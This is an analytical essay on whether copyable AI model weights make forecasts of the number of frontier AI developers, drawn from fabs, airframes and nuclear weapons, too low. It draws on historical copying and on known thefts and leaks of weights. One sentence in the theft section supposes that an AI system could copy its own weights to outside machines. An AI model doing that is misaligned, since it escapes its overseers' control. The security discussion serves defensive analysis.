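# Copyable AI model weights and forecasts drawn from physical strategic industries

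## How physical industries are used to forecast the number of AI leaders

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. How many will do so in ten years matters to regulators who worry about monopoly, governments that want their own AI industry, and diplomats who would have to bring every leading developer into an agreement. One way to guess is to count the producers that survived in older industries that also required huge upfront spending, such as chipmaking, aircraft manufacturing and nuclear weapons. The count is usually a handful.

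One objection to this method is that a trained AI model is a computer file, which people can steal, leak or give away, whereas nobody can duplicate a finished chip plant or warhead. If that difference matters, forecasts based on older industries may underestimate the number of AI leaders.

### Reference classes and fixed costs

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar to a new one and uses to predict its outcome. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes how to use one in planning a project. The planner picks a class of similar past projects, finds the spread of their results, and estimates where the new project falls in that spread, without trying to foresee the specific events that will affect its progress. Planners call this the outside view and use it to correct the optimism of people who look only at their own plans. *Delusion and Deception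 in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends the method, but adds that choosing the right class takes "both art and science" and that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes.

The class used to forecast the number of AI leaders consists of physical industries with very large up-front costs: chip fabs (semiconductor plants), airframes and nuclear weapons. This section calls it the "hardware class".

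*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) explains the economic reason to expect few producers in such industries, before arguing that this reasoning fails for AI. A firm pays its fixed cost once, however much it sells, and its marginal cost is the cost of one more unit. Suppose a single factory could make every ping-pong ball the world wants. If a rival built a second factory, competition would push the price down to marginal cost, and neither firm would earn back the cost of its factory. If F is the fixed cost and c the marginal cost, one firm can make a quantity Q for C(Q) = F + cQ. Two firms that split the same output pay 2F + cQ in total, so the second F adds no output. Economists call an industry a natural monopoly when one firm can always supply the market at a lower cost than two, that is, when C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂) for any split of Q into Q₁ and Q₂.

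AI resembles a natural monopoly because a leading model costs a great deal to create and very little to use for one more question. But most industries with high fixed costs have more than one producer. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026 that industries with very high entry costs end up with a few players. His example was cloud computing, the rental of computing power from data centres, where he counted "three, maybe four" companies. He expected the same number for AI, reasoning that a newcomer would have to raise perhaps $100 billion and master everything the incumbents do, and that its entry would then lower profit margins.

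As a hypothetical example, if AI companies together earned $40 billion a year more than it cost to serve their customers, and each had to spend $10 billion a year to keep up, at most four could cover their costs. That limit would rise if the market grew and fall if keeping up became more expensive.

Goldstein and Salib reply that it is being first that is expensive. They argue that a company can match the leader's model of six months ago for a fraction of the price, so the fixed cost does not keep rivals out of most of the market. This is also an objection to the forecast, but it is about the price of catching up and would hold even if nobody ever copied a model's weights.

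Published comparisons between AI and physical industries are looser than Amodei's comparison with the cloud. Narayanan and Kapur's *Up the Stack* compares AI with six capital-intensive industries, including semiconductor manufacturing and commercial aviation, but it examines who would profit and does not forecast the number of leaders. A reader's comment on the newsletter Interconnects comes closer, though a comment is weak authority. It likens frontier models to chip fabs, which the commenter says became natural monopolies as costs grew. Nuclear weapons mostly come up in discussions of arms control, where people ask whether AI needs something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The forecast based on semiconductors, aviation and nuclear weapons together thus combines arguments that different people make for different purposes.

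### The three counts

Three firms can make leading-edge logic chips, the most advanced computer processors: TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung* attributes this to the capital, expertise and experience required, and treats Rapidus, which is trying to become the fourth, as unproven. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all began 2-nanometre production in 2025, but Samsung has struggled with yield, the share of working chips on each wafer, and Intel does not expect world-class yields until 2027. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung had 2-nanometre devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, with TSMC's first due in the third, but still describes TSMC as dominant at the leading edge. A forecaster could defend counting either one leader or three, depending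 on how far behind a company can fall and still qualify.

The airframe figures are rougher because they come from common knowledge of the industry, not a dated tally. Airbus and Boeing build nearly all large airliners, and China's COMAC is a small third. Four makers in three countries have stealth fighters in service: Lockheed Martin in the United States, Chengdu and Shenyang in China, and Sukhoi in Russia.

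Nine states have nuclear weapons, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. They are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Together they held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 per cent of them Russian or American.

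Expense does not explain well why only nine countries have nuclear weapons, since Pakistan and North Korea built them without being rich. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* attributes the small number mainly to governments weighing the benefits and drawbacks and deciding against a weapon that many of them could have had. Anyone who uses that number to forecast AI leaders is therefore assuming that some who could compete will choose not to, as well as that competing is expensive.

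The physical industries suggest somewhere between two and nine AI leaders, with several of the figures close to three. Three industries are a very small sample, far smaller than the pool of past projects a planner would want. Goldstein and Salib place OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the frontier, and perhaps xAI. That count of three or four falls within the range, so the state of the market in 2026 is not yet a useful test of the forecasts.

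### Makers and owners

These figures all count makers, and counting owners gives a different answer. Only Lockheed Martin makes the F-35 stealth fighter, but its *F-35 Lightning II Fast Facts* (2026) lists 20 countries in the programme as of late August 2026, with more than 1,355 aircraft delivered and planned fleets ranging from 20 for Singapore to 2,456 for the American services. Not all of these countries fly it yet. According to the company, nearly 1,300 were in service across 12 countries in January 2026 (McDonald, 2026, *Lockheed Martin delivers record number of F-35s in 2025, surpasses 2021 total*).

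Far more countries have stealth fighters than can build them. Belgium and Denmark, for example, have them but cannot build them. An ally can also have a part in using a nuclear weapon that it neither owns nor made. Under NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangement, allied aircrews train to carry bombs that belong to the United States. The United Kingdom intends to join the arrangement with 12 nuclear-capable F-35s.

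For AI, the matching terms are developer and holder. A developer trains its own frontier model from scratch, while a holder has a working copy of a model, whether or not it trained it. Much of the dispute over the hardware class depends on which of the two a forecaster means by "leader".

The holder of an AI model can copy its weights, but an air force gets another F-35 only when Lockheed Martin builds one. The company produced a record 191 in 2025.

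### Training, weights and inference

The AI models discussed here each consist of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly simple program that does arithmetic with them. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), the weights start out random. During training, a computer runs the model on large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make its outputs more accurate. The trained weights are what the developer gets for the money it spent. Running the finished model to answer a question is called inference, and it requires the weights, the program and suitable hardware. Someone who has the weights can usually rewrite the program fairly easily.

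Most leading developers keep their weights on their own machines and let customers query the models over the internet. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. A hundred billion weights stored at two bytes each take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop.

The fixed cost is in training. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, a rate of about eighty-fold every five years. It projects that runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could pay for. Korinek and Vipra (2024) attribute much of the concentration in the model market to fixed costs, chiefly computing power, skilled staff and large datasets.

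Estimates of the cost of training a frontier AI model in 2026 disagree. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts a training programme at hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 and one to three billion per model by late 2027. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) puts a single run at about $1.5 billion in 2026 and $18 billion or $38 billion by 2030, depending on how scarce memory chips become. Companies publish little about what they spend, so neither figure is very reliable on its own. Even the lower one would keep most firms and many governments from trying to train such a model.

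### The objection from copying

The objection to the hardware class has four premises. Different writers supply parts of it, and the full chain is a reconstruction.

1. Nobody can duplicate a finished fab, aircraft or warhead; a second one takes a second round of materials and labour.
2. Anyone who has a model's weights can duplicate them at almost no cost.
3. People do copy frontier weights, or will.
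4. Whoever gets a copy adds a leader to the count, or at least a lineage, meaning a family of models that descends from one original training run.

From these it follows that hardware classes undercount.

Few people state premise 1 outright, perhaps because it seems obvious. Klyman and Piliero (2024) come closest in *AI and the A-bomb*, where they write that passing finished nuclear weapons to another country is "no small task" because the movement of reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across a border is fairly easy to notice. Their point concerns moving weapons, whereas premise 1 concerns making more of them. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) supports premise 1 more directly by observing that nuclear technology depends on finite raw materials found in few places. Even if spies or rivals copy a warhead's design, each new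 warhead needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium.

Horowitz and Kahn also state premise 2 directly, writing that "trained models are software, not hardware". Similarly, Narayanan and Kapur list "zero marginal cost of reproduction" among the properties that software businesses have and infrastructure businesses lack. The premise covers only the model file, and each holder still needs hardware to run it.

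The published support for premise 3 is weaker than it first looks. Horowitz and Kahn say that companies have incentives to make models widely available for profit, but a company can sell access to millions of customers without letting the weights leave its data centre. Klyman and Piliero offer better evidence by pointing out that anyone can download many models just one generation behind the frontier. But the premise requires models at the frontier, or close enough to it that their holders count as leaders.

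Premise 4 most needs an argument. If a thief copies a developer's weights, the world has one more holder but the same number of developers and lineages, because both copies descend from one training run. The hardware counts included only makers. To show that they undercount, the objector has to explain why a new holder should be counted with makers like TSMC or Lockheed Martin, when it looks more like an air force with an F-35.

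One argument for forecasting from physical industries is that training AI models still requires scarce hardware. Klyman and Piliero concede this point even as they argue against the nuclear analogy. They write that nuclear bombs and large AI models both depend on finite physical inputs, and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of the computing power needed to build models. Governments can therefore restrict who builds a cutting-edge model, even though stopping the finished model from spreading would be "next to impossible due to the nature of software". *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) similarly predicted that training of the most complex models would stay in a small number of locations while trained models spread more and more widely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*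 (2025), a proposal for new institutions to govern AI, argues that if costs rise to hundreds of billions of dollars, that trend alone will limit frontier training to a tiny number of developers.

Horowitz and Kahn doubt that the hardware will stay so scarce. They point to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia's advanced chips into China and expect Chinese firms to close the gap in chipmaking eventually. They may be right, but more countries with good chips would mean more developers, and the forecast based on the hardware class would then be wrong for a reason unrelated to copying.

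The reply works as long as having a model doesn't also give its holder the ability to make the next one. Amodei allows one counter-argument to his forecast of three or four companies. If AI models could themselves make new models, he says, that ability might spread through the whole economy. A stolen copy would then give its holder some of the skill that went into building it, though the holder would still have to get the chips.

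## What can be copied in fabs, aircraft and nuclear weapons

Nobody can duplicate a finished fab, aircraft or warhead, as the objection from copying assumes, but the knowledge behind them is much easier to copy. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, repeats press reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan the blueprints for an atomic bomb and enough highly enriched uranium for two. If the reports are right, the gift left China with less uranium but still able to use the blueprints.

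Economists call uranium a rival good, because one person's use of it leaves less for others. A blueprint is nonrival, since any number of people can use it at once. Turning the blueprint into a bomb also takes productive capacity, which includes the plant, the machine tools, the materials and the people who know how to work with them. That capacity is mostly rival, because an engineer or a furnace can only be in one place at a time, but a country can build more of it, and skilled people can train others.

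These distinctions split the fixed cost F, from the earlier comparison of one producer with two, into D, the cost of working out the design, and K, the cost of building the capacity to produce it. Let c be the cost of each unit. The first maker of Q units pays D + K + cQ. An imitator who steals the design pays rD + K + cQ, where r is the share of the development work it has to repeat anyway. Premise 1, that c is large for physical goods, is hard to dispute. How much theft helps a newcomer depends on r and K, and past attempts at copying give some idea of both.

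### Copying from captured and stolen designs

The Soviet Union copied the American B-29 bomber from intact aircraft. Three B-29s landed in the Soviet Far East in 1944 after raids on Japanese targets, and the Soviet government kept them. In 1945 Stalin ordered Andrei Tupolev's design bureau to reproduce the bomber, and its engineers took one apart piece by piece. Their copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, about two years after the order. Boeing had taken about as long to get from its first prototype contract to its first flight. Soviet mills rolled aluminium in metric thicknesses, so the engineers had to rework the structure to suit the sheet they could get, and they fitted Soviet engines and guns. The Soviet Union still built more than 800 Tu-4s, though it had no comparable bomber in production before.

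The first Soviet atomic bomb is a better test of what documents alone can do. MacKenzie (1996) tells the story in a chapter of *Knowing Machines* written with Graham Spinardi. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave a Soviet courier a description and detailed diagram of the American plutonium bomb. The United States tested that design in New Mexico the next month (the Trinity test) and then used it on Nagasaki. Later that year the papers reached Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet bomb design team. His group had begun its own design but judged that copying the American one would be safer.

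The Soviet Union tested its copy in August 1949, four years after Fuchs's papers arrived. The whole Manhattan Project had taken slightly less time. Khariton had asked for 70 people, and officials questioned why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. Making plutonium required a new industry, and the engineers struggled to cast large, even blocks of explosive and to fire all the detonators at the same instant. Khariton later claimed that Fuchs's material hardly reduced the experimental work. He had reason to stress his own team's contribution, but he also knew best what the team had to redo. The documents did give the team enough confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had.

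David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), which Dennis calls the standard source on the Soviet programme, estimates that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the American secrets. Since it tested its first bomb in 1949, that would mean spying saved it two or three years. The estimate is plausible because in 1951 the Soviet Union tested a lighter and more powerful bomb that its own scientists had designed. An American intelligence report of 1949, which Asterisk cites, gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, about four years after the actual test, but that gap mostly reflects how little American analysts knew.

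Pakistan's uranium programme also began with stolen designs. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of URENCO, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that bombs need. Khan returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with knowledge of the centrifuge designs and of the firms that sold the parts. Five to ten years later, in the first half of the 1980s, Pakistan was making weapons-grade uranium. Khan later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and could sell it again each time because he still had it. Dennis doubts that the sale helped Libya much, since it is unclear who there could have run the equipment.

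In 2020 the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC pleaded guilty in an American court to stealing trade secrets from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, and agreed to pay a $60 million fine. Engineers who had left Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary for UMC brought Micron's files with them. UMC used the information in a project, begun in 2016, to develop a memory-chip process for Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed company that was building a plant to use it. In October 2018 the American government barred its companies from supplying Jinhua without a licence. UMC suspended its work and the plan for mass production stalled. (An American judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024.) Although the secrets had already leaked, the plant still depended on American machines, which the American government could withhold.

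Chinese engineers have since tried to copy the machines too. Arena's *Stealing Like a State* cites a December 2025 Reuters report that engineers at a secret facility in Shenzhen assembled a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography system. Such systems print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. The engineers used parts salvaged from older ASML machines. Arena dates China's efforts to steal the technology back more than a decade and judges they may have partly succeeded. A prototype is still far from the reliable machines a fab needs.

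### Knowledge that documents leave out

All these copiers had to work out much that was missing from the stolen material. Some of it was tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people pass on by working together and that documents do not fully capture. Most people can ride a bicycle, but few could write instructions that would teach someone else to do it. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that building a bomb depends on such skill. They say that if every designer retired without training a successor, a later generation would have to reinvent the weapon rather than simply copy it from the files.

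MacKenzie and Spinardi draw part of their evidence from Los Alamos. The laboratory's first plan was for 43 people, because the physicists thought that the physics was nearly complete and the rest would be routine. Within three years the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but much of it came from engineering problems that nobody had foreseen, such as moulding explosives without cracks or bubbles. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, who described a judgement that designers acquire only by working beside experienced colleagues and seeing their own predictions tested. According to Dennis, it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and the United States had only about 50 such people at the height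 of the Cold War.

The other evidence is how long later programmes took, even when they had a known design to follow.

| Programme | Start | First atomic test | What it had to work from |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No earlier bomb |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Fuchs's diagram and description |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | A manual that Los Alamos veterans wrote from memory |
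| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known attempt to copy |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Some data on implosion that Soviet advisers had shredded but left legible |

Britain had the best start of any of the copiers. More than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, and they could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked. But none of them knew how to make a crucible that could withstand molten plutonium. The shaped explosive charges shrank unevenly as they cooled, and the team filled the gaps with PVC tape. Early plans for a British atomic research establishment had allowed for fewer than 400 staff, including those working on reactors. By the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on the weapon. The team changed the core of the design in 1950, because it thought the American method of assembly was unsafe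 for a bomber taking off, and changed it again in 1951, so the bomb Britain built was not a copy.

When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952, it came close to running a controlled trial of whether written records could replace experience. Livermore's cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down, but few of them had built a bomb. Their first two tests, in 1953, fizzled, and one was too weak to destroy the tower that held the device. Dennis attributes the failures to a lack of tacit knowledge. The tests are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because Livermore was deliberately trying a new kind of core, and an experienced team might have failed with it too.

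MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge limits to their evidence. The time a country takes to build the bomb also depends on how urgently it wants one, how much it spends and how soon it has enough plutonium or uranium, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. Their interviewees also had an interest in saying that experience was indispensable, since many opposed a ban on nuclear tests. And experience seems to have mattered less in moving from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb. The Americans needed seven years, the British five, the Soviets four and the Chinese three. Only France, with eight, took longer than the Americans.

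A secret American study in the 1960s also suggests that designing a basic bomb is not the main obstacle. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design one using only unclassified material. The laboratory thought their design was credible, though they never had to build it.

Tacit knowledge also loses some of its value as manufacturers build it into equipment. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one gifted technician to make it work, but now a laboratory buys a machine. Iraq tried to get a bomb in a similar way, buying furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and weapons-related software from Western companies from the mid-1970s, but it still had no bomb in 1991. An Israeli air raid had destroyed a reactor in 1981,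 but MacKenzie and Spinardi also blame a shortage of skilled people. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a determined state without stopping it. In the cost formula, r is therefore well above zero, but not high enough to stop every state.

### Stolen data and Chinese stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli (2019, *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*) argue that r has risen over time because weapons have become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. To use someone else's designs, an imitator needs what they call absorptive capacity: laboratories, test facilities, trained workers and experience from earlier projects. It also needs knowledge that is now spread across many people. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a defector could bring only a fraction of what they know.

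When Britain launched a new kind of battleship, HMS *Dreadnought*, in 1906, the naval designers of Germany, a rising power, were well behind and had ignored reports about the ship. Germany matched it within three to five years, partly because firms such as the steelmaker Krupp could apply their civilian skills to warships.

China had far more help in copying the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about fifty terabytes of data, including designs for American stealth aircraft. China also recovered an American stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia, recruited former Western engineers and bought Russian engines to study. Its J-20 entered service in 2017, about twenty years after work began, and the F-22 took roughly as long.

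Gilli and Gilli judge the J-20 inferior to the F-22 because its small forward wings make it easier to see on radar and its engines could not sustain supersonic flight efficiently. They also find the J-20 only modestly cheaper. They quote a unit cost of $100 million to $120 million, against $143 million for the F-22, and put the saving at 14 to 20 per cent, though those prices imply 16 to 30 per cent.

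The most useful number in the article is the estimated cost of restarting production of the F-22, which the United States stopped making in 2011. A 2017 Air Force study put it at about $10 billion, a quarter of the estimated cost of procuring 194 more aircraft. The Air Force already owned the design, and many of the people who had built the aircraft were still working, so the figure is a fair estimate of K plus the cost of recovering whatever know-how had been lost in six years.

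The assessment of the J-20 is less secure because much of it relies on outside observers and unnamed Chinese sources. Because little was public about the aircraft's radar and data-processing software, Gilli and Gilli infer its quality from reported problems with the flight-control software. Their evidence also stops around 2018, and by 2026 China had stealth fighters from two manufacturers in service.

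Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the earlier argument against using nuclear governance as a model for AI, and Shahryar Pasandideh replied in the same journal. *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) contains their response and an answer from Gilli and Gilli. The original article had already quoted Horowitz's earlier work as an example of the view it attacks. Horowitz had written that copying a specific technology is not difficult, and that military technology could become "lootable" as it drew more on the commercial sector. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argued that the hard part was paying for a new technology and reorganising armed forces to use it. Gilli and Gilli argue in the original article that advanced weapons now need precision and knowledge that commercial firms do not have, so a strong civilian industry no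 longer helps an imitator much.

The two sides partly measure different things. Gilli and Gilli ask whether China matched the best American fighter, which is the right question for an air force planning a war. A forecaster counting the countries that make stealth fighters would include China whether or not the J-20 is as good as the F-22. By that measure the Chinese effort succeeded, though it took two decades.

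### Why each class stays small

Producers that already had the design, the plant and the skilled people have left all three industries. They should have stayed if the difficulty of copying were what kept these industries small.

GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, licensed Samsung's 14-nanometre process in 2014 and made chips with it, with Samsung's help. In 2018 it stopped pursuing smaller sizes because it did not expect enough customers to justify the investment. A leading-edge fab costs $20 billion or more, and within a few years the most demanding buyers want something better. Rapidus, a Japanese newcomer, has a similar arrangement with IBM, which developed a 2-nanometre process but does not mass-produce chips. Rapidus sent its engineers to work alongside IBM's in New York State, which is how people usually pass on tacit knowledge. It still has to pay for the plant and find customers.

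Lockheed stopped making airliners in the 1980s after heavy losses on its TriStar, though it still knew how to build them. A new airliner costs well over $10 billion to develop, and the market is large enough for only a few makers to earn that back. Cost can also discourage countries from building their own fighters. Japan built its F-2 in the 1990s from the American F-16, with American cooperation. Gilli and Gilli cite an assessment that it was no better than the F-16 and at least twice as expensive to produce. Even a rich country with a capable industry and a willing ally can therefore find it cheaper to buy fighters than to build them, and Japan has since ordered the F-35.

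South Africa built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. It was unusual only in having built them first, since according to Asterisk about two dozen countries keep some ability to make the bomb without doing so. Forecasters in the 1960s expected many more countries to build it. In 1963 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, listed eight countries that might join the nuclear states within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had the bomb by 1973. Also in 1963, President Kennedy warned of 15 to 25 nuclear-capable states by the 1970s. Asterisk attributes this pessimism partly to an assumption that the barriers were technological, so countries would build the bomb once they could.

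Governments held back from building nuclear weapons for several reasons. The United States and the Soviet Union offered their allies protection in return for giving up nuclear ambitions, and suppliers restricted sales of sensitive equipment. Countries that went ahead risked sanctions or, as in Iraq and Syria, air strikes. According to Asterisk, a widely shared norm against acquiring the weapons may have mattered even more. None of this would limit the number of chipmakers, so a forecaster can learn little about the effect of high costs alone from the number of nuclear states.

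Decisions not to build explain the small number of nuclear-armed states better than technical difficulty does, but the difficulty also helped, because it made countries easier to persuade and cheats easier to catch. A government can weigh the drawbacks of a weapon for years only if the weapon takes years to build. Air strikes need a reactor to hit, and export controls need equipment to withhold. Dennis makes the related point that when a programme has to learn by trial and error, other governments gain time for diplomacy. If anyone could have duplicated a warhead overnight on a desktop machine, allies' guarantees and treaty inspections would have been much less effective, and the number might not have stayed at nine.

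Premise 1 therefore holds for finished objects, because each additional fab, aircraft or warhead needs its own materials and labour. It does not hold for designs, which spies, companies and governments have copied many times. It holds partly for production capacity, which newcomers can rebuild, but doing so has taken them years and billions of dollars even when they had excellent information.

The hardware counts already include producers who got in by copying. The nine nuclear states include Pakistan and Russia, which inherited the Soviet arsenal, and the stealth fighters include China's J-20. The counts are therefore not low because theft was impossible. A stronger objection is that a thief with a stolen design still had to pay K and c, while a thief who takes a model's weights has the finished product and can duplicate it for almost nothing. The history of the bomb is a reason not to assume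 that stealing the weights also gives the thief the skill of the people who trained the model.

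## How model weights are stolen, leaked and released

A model's weights are stored as a file, and the cost of copying them depends mostly on the file's size. Whether anyone copies them depends on who has access. Outsiders can steal weights from a developer's computers, insiders or trusted partners can leak them, and developers can publish them.

### The size of the file

In July 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K2 model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Base*, the page for the version without later tuning, the model has one trillion weights stored at about one byte each, so they take up about one terabyte.

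Downloading a model with N weights of b bytes each over a connection of R bits per second takes 8Nb/R seconds, because a byte is eight bits. At one gigabit per second, a fast office or home connection, Kimi K2 takes 8,000 seconds, or about two hours and 13 minutes. At 100 megabits per second, it would take 22 hours. The French company Mistral AI publishes models of up to 675 billion weights, and the largest would take an hour and a half at one byte per weight and one gigabit per second.

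The download from Hugging Face is free, so the main expense is a drive to hold the file. Even a $200 drive costs only a millionth as much as a $200 million training run. In the cost formula used for bombs and bombers, c is close to zero and the copier also avoids D, so Premise 2 holds.

The copies are also exact, unlike Tupolev's version of the B-29. Every copy of Kimi K2 contains the same trillion numbers, and a copy of a copy works as well as the original, so anyone who has the file can supply others. If each holder passed the file to one new person as fast as a one-gigabit connection allowed, the number of copies would double every two hours and 13 minutes and pass 1,000 within a day.

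### Theft

In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, which identified 38 ways an attacker could get at a model's weights. It also defined five security levels, each for a stronger kind of attacker than the one before. The lowest would probably stop an amateur, and the highest is meant to stop a top-priority operation by the most capable governments.

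In RAND's next study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend those levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. They list 44 ways these insights could get out. They consider insights harder to protect than weights, because a company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, while insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of staff. Employees can give them away in a casual conversation or a conference talk. The experts they consulted rated recruiting or tricking people as highly feasible even for weak attackers.

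A thief who steals weights gains only a copy of that model, but one who steals algorithmic insights could become a developer, because they can train a new model more cheaply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A company that was two years behind and learned those improvements could need only an eighth as much computing power, which might let it train a frontier model it could not otherwise afford. Stealing insights is closer than stealing weights to what Fuchs and Khan did for the Soviet Union and Pakistan. The two kinds of theft overlap, since weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them.

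The size of a weight file makes it harder to steal, though it hardly matters to someone downloading a published model. An attacker has to move roughly a terabyte off the developer's machines unnoticed. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabit per second, the transfer takes about three months. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic in this way. Such limits don't protect training techniques, which an employee can explain in conversation.

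Both RAND studies are about what attackers could do and how to stop them, so neither estimates how often weights are stolen. Reuters reported in autumn 2026 that few thefts of weights are known.

One of the clearest cases is from October 2022, when someone broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, an American company that sells AI tools for writing stories and drawing pictures. The company's new image model appeared on file-sharing networks within days of launch, and hobbyists built many other models from it. NovelAI had made the model by further training Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone could already download, so the theft gave more people a model from a family that was already public.

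The most recent case, from October 2026, involves Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and tunes models for more than 10,000 customers. Hackers broke into it twice. The data they reached included unfinished model weights belonging to a small number of customers, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a news item on the Chinese site DoNews. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg report, also mentions "partially created" models. Fireworks has not said whether the hackers kept the weights or what the models could do. Some were probably tuned versions of models that anyone can download, since running published models is a large part of the company's business.

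The Fireworks hackers also seem to have wanted something other than weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, links the attack to a wider crime wave in which gangs steal passwords and access keys for AI services and resell them. Google's security researchers saw some victims run up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. A criminal with a stolen key can use a leading model at the victim's expense, whereas running stolen weights would require his own hardware. The key is therefore usually more useful to this kind of thief, and stealing it doesn't create a new holder of the weights, which never leave the company that runs them.

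Governments are more likely to want the weights themselves, and their thefts are the hardest to detect. Stealing uranium leaves a shortfall in the inventory, but copying weights leaves the original in place, so the victim may have only its network logs as evidence. A government that uses a stolen model in secret has no reason to publish it, and an embarrassed company has reasons to keep quiet. Fuchs did not confess until January 1950, four and a half years after he passed on his diagram.

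The lack of known cases is fair evidence against dozens of thefts but weak evidence against two or three. Suppose each theft has a probability q of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that T thefts all stay secret is then (1 − q)ᵀ. If q is one in five, three thefts would all stay secret about half the time and ten about one time in nine. If q is one in twenty, ten would all stay secret 60 per cent of the time. Nobody knows q, and for a careful intelligence service it could be lower than one in twenty.

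There is some indirect evidence that Chinese companies do not routinely have the best American weights. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei complained of "industrial-scale" efforts in China to train models on the outputs of American ones. A company that already had the weights would have less need for the outputs, though it might still find them useful. This is weak evidence about what China's intelligence services have, since they might not share what they steal with the country's AI companies.

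An AI system with access to its own weights could in principle copy them to outside machines without a human stealing them.

### Leaks

Meta announced its LLaMA language models in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. The models ranged from 7 billion to 65 billion weights and together took up a little over 200 gigabytes. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and they spread over file-sharing networks. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not retrieve those already downloaded. Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had written new software that ran the smallest model on a laptop, which illustrates how little protection a developer gets from keeping only the program secret.

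The leak gave many people a good model, though not the best one. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-4, which was much better. In July 2023 Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, and allowed most commercial uses. The leak therefore gave the public large Llama models a few months before Meta did.

A Mistral model also leaked in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-weight model to Hugging Face and people noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's own. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an old model. He did not demand its removal, but commented on the page that the uploader might credit Mistral. He also explained that Mistral had made the model by further training Llama 2, so this leak, like the NovelAI theft, spread a model built on published weights.

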